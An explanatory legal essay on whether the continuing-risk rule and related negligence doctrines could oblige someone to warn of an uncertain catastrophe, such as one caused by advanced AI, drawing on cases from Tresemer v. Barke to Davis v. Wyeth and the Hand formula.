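# Whether an uncertain catastrophe can trigger a legal duty to warn

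## How creating a danger gives rise to a duty to warn

Under the law of negligence, a person who carelessly injures someone else must pay for the injury. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract, and in the United States judges have developed most of its rules case by case. Under some of these rules, a person who digs a trench across a footpath, or whose car breaks down on a dark road, may have to warn anyone about to run into it, including strangers. Anyone at the scene could see these dangers. Other dangers are uncertain, such as a catastrophe that advanced artificial intelligence might cause, which has not happened and which experts dispute. Whether the duty to warn can cover them depends on how the rule works in ordinary cases and on what a claimant has to prove.

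American lawyers usually quote the rules from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, writes and revises it. The Restatement has appeared in three versions, and none binds a court until that court adopts it. Judges still rely heavily on the Restatements. Schwartz and Appel (2011), in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties under the Third Restatement*, cite a count of 125,000 references in published opinions by March 1994. They also note that in 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court declined to adopt any section of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm.

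### The default: no duty to strangers

A person who has done nothing to endanger a stranger has no legal duty to rescue or warn that stranger. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) begins with a pedestrian who steps in front of a moving car. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid the collision, but a bystander who sees it coming may keep silent. In the leading American treatise on torts, William Prosser described an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope at hand who may lawfully "sit on the dock, smoke his cigarette, and watch the man drown". Prosser thought some of the decisions applying this rule were shocking, but courts have stood by them. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a man who saw a co-worker drowning had no legal obligation to rescue him.

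All three Restatements keep this default. Under § 314 of the First and Second, realizing that someone needs help does not in itself create a duty to give it. Under § 37 of the Third, a person whose conduct has not created a risk of physical or emotional harm owes no duty of care unless a court finds that one of a short list of exceptions applies.

Several exceptions rest on a relationship, such as an innkeeper's with a guest or a school's with its students. The best-known American duty to warn is one of these. Under *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Another exception covers people who promise or begin to help someone and then let that person down. Neither is much use to a stranger whom nobody has undertaken to protect,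 who has to rely instead on the exception for people who created the danger.

### The continuing-risk rule in three wordings

Lawyers call this exception the continuing-risk rule. A person whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, including by warning people if necessary. The usual example is a car that stalls in the middle of the road. Its driver must take reasonable care to protect oncoming traffic, even if the stall was not the driver's fault.

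The First Restatement (1934) put the rule in § 321, which applied to someone who had no reason to think an act unreasonably dangerous when doing it, but who later realized or should have realized that it was, "because of a change of circumstances or fuller knowledge acquired by the actor". Circumstances change, for example, when someone suddenly appears in the path of a golfer's ball, and the golfer owes that person care from then on. For fuller knowledge, Nora Freeman Engstrom, writing in the online journal Jotwell, adapts an illustration from 1934. On a Friday afternoon Mel lends his car to his neighbor Fielding, reasonably believing that it runs well. That evening Mel's wife mentions that the brakes had been sluggish earlier in the day. Mel does not tell Fielding, and on Saturday the brakes fail and Fielding is hurt. Mel is subject to liability although he was blameless when he lent the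 car. Only his knowledge changed overnight, and the rule would apply in the same way to a danger that scientists uncover gradually, long after the act that created it.

The Second Restatement (1965) kept § 321 but dropped the condition that the act had looked safe at the time. Anyone who later realizes, or should realize, that their act has created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care, whether the act was innocent or careless. It also replaced "bodily harm" with "physical harm", which includes damage to property. Section 322 covered people whom the actor had already hurt and left helpless.

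The Third Restatement merged the two rules into § 39, published in 2012. The duty now arises when earlier conduct, "even though not tortious, creates a continuing risk of physical harm", so the conduct need not have been wrongful. But § 39 added a requirement that the harm be "of a type characteristic of the conduct". In the drafters' illustration, a man takes a friend to a basketball game. The friend, upset by his team's defeat, slips on the stairs and is badly hurt. He would not have been there without the invitation, but falling on the stairs is not a type of harm characteristic of taking someone to a game, so the host owes him no duty under § 39.

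Under section 302 of the Second Restatement of Torts, as reprinted in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), an act may be negligent even if the risk is of harm through the foreseeable action of a third person, an animal or a force of nature.

Section 39 also removes the actor's knowledge from the statement of the duty, which may be the more important change for uncertain dangers. Under the 1934 and 1965 wording, a duty arose only once the actor realized, or should have realized, that the act was unreasonably dangerous. Under § 39, creating the risk is enough, and the actor's knowledge bears instead on whether the actor behaved reasonably. Judges decide whether a duty exists, but juries usually decide whether someone behaved reasonably. In a state that follows § 39, a defendant who argues that nobody could have known will therefore more often have to make that argument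 to a jury. Much also depends on the phrase "creating a risk", a concept that Stapleton (2009), in *The Restatement's Risk Architecture*, thought needed clarification.

Abraham and Kendrick doubt that the continuing-risk cases are really an exception, and see them as conventional negligence under another name. A driver who fails to brake can be described as merely failing to act, but everyone treats the case as ordinary carelessness. A landlord who must guard tenants against burglars is said to have an "affirmative duty", but that duty requires what is also required of the driver, which is to anticipate a risk and take precautions. The Third Restatement's drafters conceded part of this point. Schwartz and Appel report that a comment in the 2005 draft acknowledges that the general duty of care in § 7 might already cover what § 39 covers. The contribution of § 39 is clearest when the conduct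 was blameless and has ended but the danger continues.

### A hazard discovered after the act

A medical implant fits that description. In August 1972 Dr. Morton Barke fitted Donna Sue Tresemer with a Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb. He saw her only on that occasion. According to his affidavit, the device was then among the most popular on the market, and doctors raised serious questions about its general safety only about two years later, shortly before it was withdrawn. Tresemer said she first learned the cause of her injuries in May 1975. She sued in April 1976, alleging among other things that Barke had learned of the danger and had not told her. The trial court gave judgment for Barke without a trial.

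In *Tresemer v. Barke*, Stephens (1978), writing for the California Court of Appeal, treated the insertion separately from Barke's later failure to warn. Tresemer's complaint about the insertion failed because she had filed nothing to contradict Barke's account of 1972. Her complaint about the failure to warn survived, which Stephens based on the continuing relationship between doctor and patient and on "common negligence". There was also a practical reason for the duty. The maker of a prescription product generally meets its own duty by warning doctors, so if doctors had no duty to pass on a hazard discovered later, it was hard to see who would tell the patient.

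Stephens quoted Prosser's treatise, not § 321, for the broader principle. Prosser wrote that courts had formerly found no duty where the original danger came from innocent conduct, but that recent decisions had begun to recognize one, slowly and "with extreme caution".

The case is easy to overstate. The court sent it back for further proceedings and did not find Barke liable. Tresemer was his patient, so the decision is weaker authority for a duty to strangers. She also alleged that he had actual knowledge of the danger, so Stephens did not need to decide whether the "serious question" of mid-1974 would have obliged Barke to warn her while the profession was still unsure, which is the issue a disputed danger would raise.

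### When silence is negligent

Someone who owes a duty of care does not always have to issue a warning. Engstrom points out in Jotwell that the driver of a stalled car may act reasonably by waiting, depending on the road. Under Section 18 of the Third Restatement, a person whose conduct creates a risk can be negligent for failing to warn of it if they know or should know that the risk exists and that those exposed to it will be unaware of it. It must also be possible that a warning would reduce the risk.

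Tresemer's allegations easily meet these requirements. She said that her doctor knew of the hazard and she did not, and a patient who is warned can ask to have the device removed. The requirements are harder to meet when the danger is uncertain. If qualified experts disagree about a hazard, a defendant can argue that the most anyone should have known was that a controversy existed. The requirement that people be unaware is also harder to meet, because people probably know about a danger that newspapers discuss every week. However, knowing that a technology worries people is different from knowing that a particular company has found a particular fault in its own product. Finally, the warning needs only a chance of helping, but a very general warning about a very large disaster could fail even that requirement. An oncoming driver who is warned can slow down, while a person who hears of a danger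 that no individual can avoid may be unable to use the information.

### Where doubt about the danger can end a claim

A claimant suing over negligent silence must prove four things: that the defendant owed care (duty), that the defendant failed to take it (breach), that the claimant suffered harm of a kind the law recognizes (injury), and that the failure caused that harm (causation). The court considers a remedy, usually money, only after the claimant has proved all four. First-year law students have learned this list for at least a century, according to Jotwell's *Punching up on the Tort of Negligence*. The piece reviews an article in which Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry argue that claimants should have remedies even without harm. Their proposal would change the law, so a claimant today still has to plan on proving all four elements.

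Doubt about the danger can be fatal at any of these stages. Mel's car is a convenient way to see how.

A judge who thinks that lending the car created no relevant risk can dismiss the case for lack of a duty before a jury hears any evidence. This should be uncommon under the Third Restatement. For The Defense's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (2010), a guide for defense lawyers, describes § 7 as a presumption that everyone owes reasonable care, which courts can set aside only in an exceptional case and for a stated reason of principle or policy. California judges have had more discretion. The factors Stephens quoted from earlier decisions include how foreseeable the harm was and how certain it is that the claimant suffered an injury.

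If the judge lets the case go on and Mel's wife had said only that the pedal felt a bit odd, a jury might decide that a reasonable lender would have thought no more about it. The claim would then fail because breach had not been proved. The question of breach depends on how likely an accident was, how bad it would be, and how easy it was to make a phone call.

If Fielding drives all weekend and comes home unhurt, he ordinarily has no claim, however dangerous the brakes were. Judge Frank Easterbrook stated the rule as "no injury, no tort". Scheuerman (2013) discusses Toyota owners who sought damages over sudden unintended acceleration although their own cars had never suddenly accelerated. Many courts have dismissed such suits, some for lack of standing and others for lack of causation.

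To prove causation, Fielding has to show that the brakes caused the collision, rather than ice or his own speed, and that a warning would have kept him off the road. Proving the first point may take years of expert evidence when scientists dispute whether a hazard can produce a given harm at all. Section 29 of the Third Restatement also limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. If a tire bursts and the brakes play no part, Mel's silence about the brakes does not make him liable for the crash.

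Damages compensate for harm that has already happened. Someone who wants to prevent a harm must instead ask for an anticipatory order, which is a court order against a threatened harm. This is difficult because they must persuade a judge about what will happen.

An accident proves that the brakes could fail, and the dispute is then about what Mel knew on Friday night. Before the accident, even overwhelming evidence about the brakes would not give Fielding a claim for damages, because nobody would yet have suffered the injury such a claim requires. A person can therefore have a duty to warn before anyone can sue for damages, in the sense that a court may later hold their silence against them.

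### How often courts use the rule

Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025), in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, find that 31 American jurisdictions have adopted the continuing-risk rule. Their test for adoption is easy to pass, since it requires only that at least one court in the jurisdiction has applied the rule and none has rejected it. But Engstrom's review in Jotwell, which describes a May 2025 draft, reports that courts cite the rule frequently only in Texas and West Virginia. In all other jurisdictions, fewer than ten cases have relied on it.

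Courts have had many chances to apply the rule. Cardi and his co-authors identified numerous cases in which it would clearly have given the defendant a duty. In many of them, the court debated duty exhaustively without mentioning the rule.

They offer two explanations. Judges and lawyers may not know about the rule, and their ignorance would then perpetuate itself: "Courts fail to apply the rule, so attorneys fail to argue it". Or judges may know the rule and find it too open-ended. Engstrom responds that the characteristic-risk limit in § 39 already gives the rule workable bounds. Cardi and his co-authors propose an additional limit, which they hope might reduce the courts' apparent resistance.

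Abraham and Kendrick's argument suggests another explanation. If continuing-risk cases are ordinary negligence cases, a judge can often reach the right result under the general duty of care without relying on § 39. That would explain the cases in which nobody disputed the duty. It is a weaker explanation for those in which the parties argued over duty at length, since one side would have wanted to cite a rule that settled the point. Still, some courts do reach the same result by another route. Stephens did so by quoting Prosser, and a count of decisions that rely on the rule by name could miss others like it. Even with those included, a lawyer who wanted to extend the rule to a danger whose existence is disputed would have few decisions to work from.

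## When a possible future harm counts as a danger already created

Courts have rarely applied the continuing-risk rule, so any analysis of whether it covers an uncertain danger has to start with the text of § 39. The section applies when "prior conduct" creates a "continuing risk" of physical harm "of a type characteristic of the conduct". Three invented examples show where this wording is hard to apply.

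A harm that has not yet happened may be uncertain for different reasons. Suppose a patient has a contraceptive implant that gives some women serious infections. Everyone agrees that the device is dangerous, but whether she falls ill depends on how her body reacts. In another town, a factory let a solvent seep into the wells for ten years and then closed. Some toxicologists think the solvent causes kidney disease, and others think it is harmless at the doses people drank, so there may be no danger at all. A third case is a company that has designed a machine that could explode and flatten the surrounding streets. The company has not built the machine, and it will hurt nobody unless someone decides to build it.

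### Finished and unfinished conduct

The doctor's conduct ended when the patient went home, and the factory owner's ended when the factory closed, so both count as "prior". If the factory were still running, its owner would owe ordinary care under § 7, as a driver does while driving, and that care can include a warning. According to a comment to § 37, which Abraham and Kendrick quote, a seller who fails to warn about a hidden defect has not merely failed to act, because the seller's whole course of conduct, including the sale, created the risk. The neighbors of a working factory can therefore rely on § 7 and do not need § 39.

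The drafters kept § 39 separate partly in deference to earlier courts, which had treated these cases as exceptions to the no-duty rule, and partly because the risky conduct in a § 39 case has stopped while the risk continues. That distinction can be hard to draw. In one of the drafters' own examples, a company properly insulates its overhead power lines, and the insulation wears away over the years. They thought courts would probably apply § 7, even though the company seems to have finished acting and left a danger behind. Abraham and Kendrick, who regard all these cases as ordinary negligence, doubt that the distinction matters. They ask whether a tugboat owner who decides not to carry a radio has finished acting or is following a continuing policy.

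The line could determine the outcome of a case in at least one situation. Stapleton imagines someone who gives a neighbor a tin of food, with no way of knowing it is contaminated, and finds out later. On one reading of § 7, the giver satisfied the duty by being careful when giving the tin, and the duty then ended. A duty to telephone the neighbor would have to come from another rule, and § 39 provides one. The doctor who fitted the implant is in much the same position.

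A separate rule, § 10 of the Restatement's 1998 volume on products, covers commercial sellers. As the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire has described it, a seller is liable for harm caused by failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. The rule applies even if the product was not defective when sold. Section 39 therefore applies mainly to finished acts by people who were not selling a product, such as Mel, who lent his car, or the owner of the closed factory.

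### What it means to create a risk

Stapleton's main complaint about the 2005 draft of the Third Restatement is that the drafters based its duty rules on the phrase "creates a risk" but never defined it. They also used it inconsistently. Some comments describe all negligence as creating a risk, but under the drafters' own scheme, a parent who negligently fails to feed a child has not created one.

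She pieced together a definition from examples scattered through the comments. Conduct creates a risk if it is an affirmative act that raises the total physical risk to others above what it would have been without the act. A parent who doesn't feed a child has not acted in this sense, so the duty to feed the child has to come from their relationship. A bar that serves a drunk customer has created a risk, even though the customer does the driving.

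This definition does not depend on what the actor knew. Stapleton gives the example of a light touch of hands in 1609, which created a risk because it could have passed on an infection, although nobody at the time could have discovered that. Under a comment to § 39, however, an actor cannot be in breach until the risk is objectively foreseeable.

On this reading, the owner had a duty of care from the first day if the solvent raised the townspeople's chance of disease, whatever anyone believed, and never had one if it did not, however alarming the early studies looked. The toxicologists' disagreement is therefore no reason to deny a duty, but while it lasts nobody can be sure that one exists. The drafters accepted that, where no more specific rule applies, the factfinder must decide whether the conduct created a risk before anyone can say whether § 7 imposed a duty. A judge might instead read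 "risk" as whatever danger the evidence available at the time supports, so that a well-founded suspicion would be enough. Nothing in the wording of § 39 rules out this second reading, but it fits badly with the touch of hands in 1609.

The choice between these readings would rarely matter in a suit for damages, since a sick claimant has to prove anyway that the solvent could cause the sickness. It matters more to people who want to know what the owner should tell them now.

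Stapleton's definition also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which defendants can exploit. The drafters discuss a shop in a dangerous, isolated neighborhood, and suggest that whether it creates a risk of crime depends on whether its customers would have faced an equal risk elsewhere. Abraham and Kendrick reply that under this approach, a driver who hits a pedestrian on a busy road could argue that another car would have been in the same place. Nobody would accept that excuse from a driver, and nobody should accept it from a company that builds the exploding machine and says a competitor would have built one anyway.

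### When properly done work creates no risk

The Iowa Supreme Court has read "creates a risk" more narrowly than Stapleton does. Mansfield (2012), in *Troy McCormick and Lynn McCormick v. Nikkel & Associates, Inc*, considered an electrical subcontractor that had done its work properly, locked the equipment and handed control to the property owner. Six days later, the equipment shocked Troy McCormick, who worked for the owner. The owner had failed to cut the power, contrary to various warnings and regulations. According to an earlier appeal opinion from the Iowa Courts, McCormick complained that the subcontractor "failed to inform" him that the equipment had power. The parties also disputed whether anyone had told the owner that the line was live.

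The court held that the subcontractor owed McCormick no duty. *Who's in Control?* (Koopmans, 2012) gives the vote as four to three. Waterman later summarized the court's two grounds in a dissent in *Hoyt v. Gutterz Bowl & Lounge* (2013). First, liability follows control, and the subcontractor had given up control. Second, there was no evidence of a defect in the subcontractor's work, so it had not created a "risk of physical harm" within the meaning of § 7. Hecht, dissenting in part, accused the majority of confusing the existence of a duty with the scope of liability.

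The second ground is hard to reconcile with Stapleton's definition. Live equipment can kill someone who opens it, even if an electrician has wired it well. If only defective work creates a risk, the rule would cover few of the people it was designed for, who did nothing wrong at the time. But the court was interpreting § 7, not § 39, and its ruling on control would have been enough to decide the case.

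That ruling is the more serious obstacle for the patient with the implant, since her doctor gave up control of the device too. The cases differ, though, because the property owner could cut the power, while a patient who has heard nothing about infections has no reason to act. Iowa's judges relied on control again in a later case about a trenching injury. According to On Brief, they held that a general contractor owed no duty to an independent contractor's employee because it had not retained control over the details of the work.

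Stapleton also thinks control is the right foundation, but she calls § 39 "incoherent" and would replace it with duties for people who control dangerous things. Someone who locks a gun in a box on a high shelf has acted carefully and finished acting, but she has no doubt that a court would hold the owner to a duty for as long as the gun stays there. She would also require the owner to act if control is lost. In Iowa, losing control helped to end the subcontractor's duty, but under her proposal it can create one. The two positions may be compatible, because a subcontractor who returns equipment to its owner has not lost control of it the way the owner of a stolen gun has.

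### A danger that depends on someone's next decision

Unlike the implant in the patient's body and the solvent in the wells, the machine exists only on paper. The company has still arguably created a continuing risk, because drawing up plans and raising money has made an explosion more likely. Stapleton's definition covers perils that arise long after the act, since the neighbor may not open the tin for years, and perils that depend on other people's choices, as in the case of the bar. Taken literally, the definition would give the company a duty of care to the neighbors from the first day of design work.

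I would be a stretch to call that a continuing risk.

The acts Stapleton collects from the Restatement, such as driving a car, storing chemicals or handing someone a weapon, nearly all involve a thing or an activity that can already hurt people. "Continuing" also suggests a risk that continues after the actor stops. If the company abandons its drawings and nobody else has them, no risk remains. *Tresemer* and *McCormick* do not show otherwise, because both concerned equipment already in place.

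Whether a possible harm counts as a danger already created depends largely on who must make the next decision. If only the company can build the machine, it has not finished acting and still controls whether the danger ever exists. Once it starts building or testing something that could explode, it owes the neighbors ordinary care under § 7, and that care may include a warning. Before then, the obvious precaution is to change the design.

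If the company has published its design, it has done its part in creating the danger and cannot take the design back. Whether harm follows now depends on strangers, as it does when someone hands over a gun, so § 39 fits much better. The comparison to a gun is much weaker, though, if others would need years and a great deal of money to build the design. The same distinction would separate an AI system that a developer has released from one it only plans to train. Stapleton expects judges facing a new kind of duty to weigh policy, whatever label they use, so the literal meaning of "creates" is unlikely to settle such a case.

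### How much the characteristic-risk limit excludes

Abraham and Kendrick point out that the drafters gave no explanation for requiring the harm to be characteristic of the conduct. The accompanying note cites only one case, in which the court found no duty and did not use the phrase. The phrase seems to come from § 20, which holds people liable for abnormally dangerous activities even if they were not negligent.

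The drafters compared the "characteristic" limit in § 39 to the rule in § 29, under which Mel would not have to pay for a crash caused by a burst tire. Abraham and Kendrick think the comparison fails. When someone has been careless, a court can work out which risks count by asking what made the conduct careless. But § 39 can also apply to someone who was blameless at the time, and then a court can't identify the risks that way. Abraham and Kendrick conclude that "characteristic" is little more than a label.

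The label is easy to apply to an implant that leads to infection or a machine that explodes, but harder to apply to the solvent. Abraham and Kendrick observe that people's sense of which risks belong to an activity depends on cultural understandings, and a newly suspected hazard may not yet be part of those understandings. The outcome then depends on how generally the judge describes the harm. A judge who asks whether poisoning is characteristic of leaking chemicals into wells will say yes, but one who asks whether kidney disease is characteristic of running this kind of factory might say no because the link is new.

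The limit also excludes harms by type, not by probability. An explosion is characteristic of a machine under high pressure even if the chance of one is tiny. Because the limit appears in § 39, not § 7, it does not narrow the duty of a factory still operating or a company still building.

### Whether everyone would have to warn

Almost everything people do creates some risk. Abraham and Kendrick argue that if everyone who created a continuing risk had to take care to prevent the harm, only a pure bystander would escape the duty. That result need not be absurd. Bachar (2024) would go further and replace the no-duty default with a general duty to warn, which would cover informed bystanders. But the criteria Bachar discusses include certainty, which a disputed catastrophe lacks.

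In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court refused to presume a duty from risk creation. A family argued that an employer should have warned a worker about carrying asbestos fibers home, and asked the court to adopt the Third Restatement's framework, but the court declined. In Arizona a claimant must prove that a duty exists, and *Quiroz v. Alcoa Inc. Case Brief* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2018) identifies special relationships and public policy as the possible sources. The law firm Bowman and Brooke cites the decision for the point that "risk creation" is so broad that it yields a duty almost whenever a defendant injures someone. That criticism would also apply to § 39, which relies on the same idea.

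Defenders of the Restatement can answer that staying silent about most trivial risks does not breach the duty to warn. A shop that sells kitchen knives creates a risk of cuts, and that risk is characteristic of knives, but the shop can stay silent because its customers already know about it.

This answer is good on who will ultimately have to pay, but weaker on who will have to go to trial. In *Hoyt*, a bar owner ejected a customer who had been taunting another man, and the man he had taunted then allegedly attacked him in the parking lot. The Iowa Supreme Court sent the claim against the bar to a jury. Waterman and two colleagues thought the bar had so clearly acted reasonably that no trial was needed. The bar's duty came from its relationship with its customers, not from creating a risk, but the question of breach was the same. Judges can still dismiss a claim when reasonable people could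 reach only one conclusion, but *Hoyt* shows that judges may disagree about when that is.

A warning about a catastrophe is an awkward case for the breach stage because the possible harm is enormous and the burden of warning may be very small. Both considerations favor warning even when the catastrophe is unlikely. Even without the further limit that Cardi and his co-authors propose, judges can refuse to impose a duty in other ways. According to Smith (2023), the Iowa Supreme Court has reaffirmed several no-duty doctrines since it adopted the Third Restatement's approach.

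Courts can also limit a duty to a particular group of victims. After a blackout in New York City, the state's highest court held in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) that the power company's liability extended only to people who had a contract with it. A court could draw a similar line for a disaster that threatens millions of people. This would protect the defendant from almost unlimited claims, but it would exclude strangers, who most need a duty based on creating the danger.

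## How likely the harm must be

Someone who owes a duty of care can still argue that the harm was too unlikely to require a warning. Negligence law sets no minimum probability for deciding this. Judges and juries weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. English judges excused a cricket club whose members knew that balls occasionally landed in the road, while American judges required a warning about a vaccine that paralyzed fewer than one person per million doses.

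### The Hand formula

The best-known version of this comparison comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug came to take another barge out from a pier in New York harbor. Workers cast off and readjusted some mooring lines for the job, and a neighboring barge, the *Anna C*, broke adrift and sank. The employee who should have been watching it had gone ashore. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. He considered the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happened (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a summary for law students, a defendant is liable if

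B < P × L

Hand put no numbers on the barge, but we can put some on Mel's car. Suppose the sluggish brakes had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a crash over the weekend, and that a crash would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $500, and a phone call costs almost nothing, so Mel should have called. If the chance was one in a billion, the expected loss is a twentieth of a cent, which is too little to justify even a phone call.

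Written this way, the formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. New brakes might do that, but a phone call only gives Fielding a reason to leave the car at home. The proper comparison is between the risk with the warning and the risk without it:

B < (P without warning − P with warning) × L

If there is an even chance that Fielding would listen, the call halves the risk and is worth $250. If he would drive anyway, the call is worth nothing, however bad the brakes are. Other precautions also leave some risk, but the correction matters most for warnings because they work only if the listener acts on them.

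### A cricket ball and an oil spill

On August 9, 1947, a batsman hit a ball out of the Cheetham Cricket Club's ground and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road just under 100 yards away. The ball had cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Two members of more than thirty years' standing said they had seen nothing like it there. Balls had reached the road about six times in roughly thirty years. (Lord Porter recalled the period as 38 years, and Lord Reid later gave it as 28.)

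In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the House of Lords found that a cricket club had not been negligent when a ball hit out of its ground injured a passer-by. The judges accepted that the accident was foreseeable, but Lord Porter said that if this were enough for liability, nobody could safely drive a car or fly an airplane. Lord Reid asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person, thinking about safety, would have done nothing. He thought it was, but only just, and he would not have excused the club if the risk had been more than "extremely small". As a rough illustration of such a risk, if each of the six balls hit out of the ground in 28 years had a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting somebody, a ball would hit a passer-by about once in 4,700 years.

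The High Court of Justice's *Lewis v. Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) contrasts *Bolton* with *Miller v. Jackson* (1977), in which a cricket club was held liable after balls repeatedly landed on a neighbor's property. One of the appeal judges in *Miller* thought the club was negligent every time a ball came over the fence and did damage.

Lord Reid returned to *Bolton* fifteen years later, in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. In October 1951 the engineers of the *Wagon Mound* had carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two ships, and two days later it caught fire. Such oil is very hard to light on open water. The trial judge found that a careful officer would have thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, and concluded that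 the damage was not reasonably foreseeable.

The Privy Council disagreed, holding that a reasonable person may neglect a small but real risk only with a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offense and wasted money. In Hand's terms, the burden of precaution (B) was negative, so any real risk was enough to require them to prevent the spill.

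An earlier case over the same fire had reached the opposite result. The wharf's owners sued, and the trial judge found that the defendant could not have been expected to know that the oil would burn on water. The owners had a reason not to prove otherwise. Their own manager had let the welding continue, so if the engineers should have foreseen a fire, he might be expected to have foreseen it too, and at that time a claimant's own carelessness was a complete defense. The court could assess the likelihood of fire only from the evidence the parties chose to present.

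Lawyers disagree about whether these English decisions really weigh costs. In *The refreshing SCC*, a message to an online discussion group, Wright (2008) reads them as applying a stricter rule, under which exposing others to a substantial risk is negligent whatever it would cost to avoid, unless the people at risk benefit enough to justify it. Cost can excuse only smaller risks. Lord Reid's speech in *Bolton* supports this reading. He said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk. For a very unlikely catastrophe, though, the question under both readings is whether the defendant had a good reason to keep quiet.

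### One in 14,000

Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since the age of nine. In 1984 a surgeon, Christopher Rogers, operated on it. She then developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that spreads from an injured eye to the healthy one, and lost the sight in her left eye. The condition followed about one in 14,000 such operations, and slightly more among patients with an old injury like hers. Rogers had operated with proper skill, but it had not occurred to him to mention the danger.

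In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that a doctor must warn of a "material" risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant, or one that the doctor should know this particular patient would think significant. Whitaker had questioned her surgeon, Rogers, "incessantly" about complications and had even asked whether someone could cover her good eye during surgery. The risk at issue was about 1 in 14,000. Other complications were more common, but this was the only one that could leave her blind in both eyes. The court upheld an award of $808,564, which implies an expected loss of about $58 per patient. That is more than the cost of the time needed to give a warning, but the judges did not base their decision on this comparison.

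Some reputable doctors testified that they would not have warned her either. The judges found that evidence useful but held that the court should decide what a patient needs to know. In *Sidaway*, an earlier English case, a patient lost over a risk of one to two percent, more than a hundred times larger than hers, so the size of the risk does not explain either result. The House of Lords in *Sidaway* left the decision about warnings largely to medical opinion, and the patient also had no reliable evidence that her surgeon had said nothing.

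The trial judge found that Whitaker would have refused the operation if she had been warned of the risk, a finding the High Court of Australia noted in a later case. She also had a doctor she could question, unlike most people threatened by a stranger's activity.

### Fewer than one in a million

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy man of 39, took a dose of live polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he showed symptoms of polio, and he remained paralyzed from the waist down. Six months before his dose, the Surgeon General had estimated that this type of vaccine caused less than one case of polio per million doses. Most of the victims were adults, so a government committee recommended that mass campaigns give it only to children, but local posters urged everyone to "KO Polio". Wyeth, the manufacturer, enclosed extracts from the Surgeon General's report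 with each bottle of 100 doses, but the pharmacist who ran the clinic did not read them.

In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the vaccine maker Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was not unreasonable. Judge Merrill of the Ninth Circuit rejected this purely statistical approach. Wyeth had to make sure a warning reached people if the severity and probability of the harm, weighed against the benefit they sought, called for a "true choice judgment". Merrill accepted that some risks are too minor compared with the benefit to need a warning, but he did not consider the risk of paralysis one of them. The court ordered a new trial, in which a jury would still have to decide whether the vaccine had caused Davis's illness.

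Merrill also compared the vaccine's risk with that of catching polio naturally. Officials had predicted that about 0.9 in every million adults would catch paralytic polio naturally in 1962, so Davis seemed about as likely to get polio from the vaccine as without it. Friedman criticizes this comparison in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*. The 0.9 per million was the rate for a single year, while a vaccine protects people for longer. Over thirty years at the same rate, the natural risk would be about 27 per million. But the vaccine estimate was an average across adults and children, and children were hardly at risk from it, so the true figure for a man of 39 was higher.

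If Merrill's figures were right, the warning had almost no value under the Hand formula, because an adult who refused the vaccine would only have exchanged one risk of polio for another of the same size. But Merrill concluded that because the risks were so evenly balanced, the choice belonged to Davis. His reasoning protects a person's right to decide, even when the decision doesn't change the expected number of injuries. He also cited a 1957 case about a deodorant that endangered very few users, in which the judges said that duties to warn "are not, in all cases, measured by quantitative standards".

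In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit extended the rule to an ordinary public clinic. Anita Reyes was eight months old when a nurse in Mission, Texas, gave her Wyeth's vaccine in May 1970. About two weeks later she fell ill with polio, which paralyzed her from the waist down. The nurse had read Wyeth's leaflet, but nurses at the clinic did not pass its warnings on to parents. The court upheld the jury's $200,000 award, although Judge Wisdom called the risk "statistically miniscule" and gave no figure for it.

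Judge Wisdom added two conditions to Merrill's test. The risk must be predictable across the population, even if nobody can say who will be hurt, and the person warned must have a reasonable alternative. Anita's parents had one, because an older vaccine made from killed virus could not give her polio. Wisdom also presumed that her parents would have heeded a warning, unless Wyeth could prove otherwise. That presumption spares claimants from proving how much difference a warning would have made, which is the hardest part of the corrected formula for them.

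Both decisions applied strict liability, under which a company can be liable for selling an unreasonably dangerous product even if it was not careless, so they are only indirect authority on negligence. They also concerned people who swallowed the dangerous product themselves and could have declined it.

### A "substantial" risk after the sale

The Restatement's rule on warnings after a sale looks more demanding. Section 10 of the 1998 products volume, which the District of New Hampshire quotes in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), sets four conditions. First, the seller must have reason to know that the product poses "a substantial risk of harm". Second, the seller must be able to identify the people to warn and to assume that they do not know of the risk. Third, a warning must be able to reach those people, and they must be able to act on it. Fourth, the risk must be great enough to justify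 the burden of warning them.

The drafters wanted judges to check for evidence on all four points before letting a jury hear the claim, because tracing past buyers is usually a large undertaking. In *Jenks*, Roderick Jenks had fallen from the back of a golf car at a racetrack in 2006. Tracing was not much of an obstacle there, because the manufacturer, Textron, knew which dealer owned the car. Three years before the fall, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had written to Textron to ask for a warning on the back of its cars. The judge allowed the claim to go forward.

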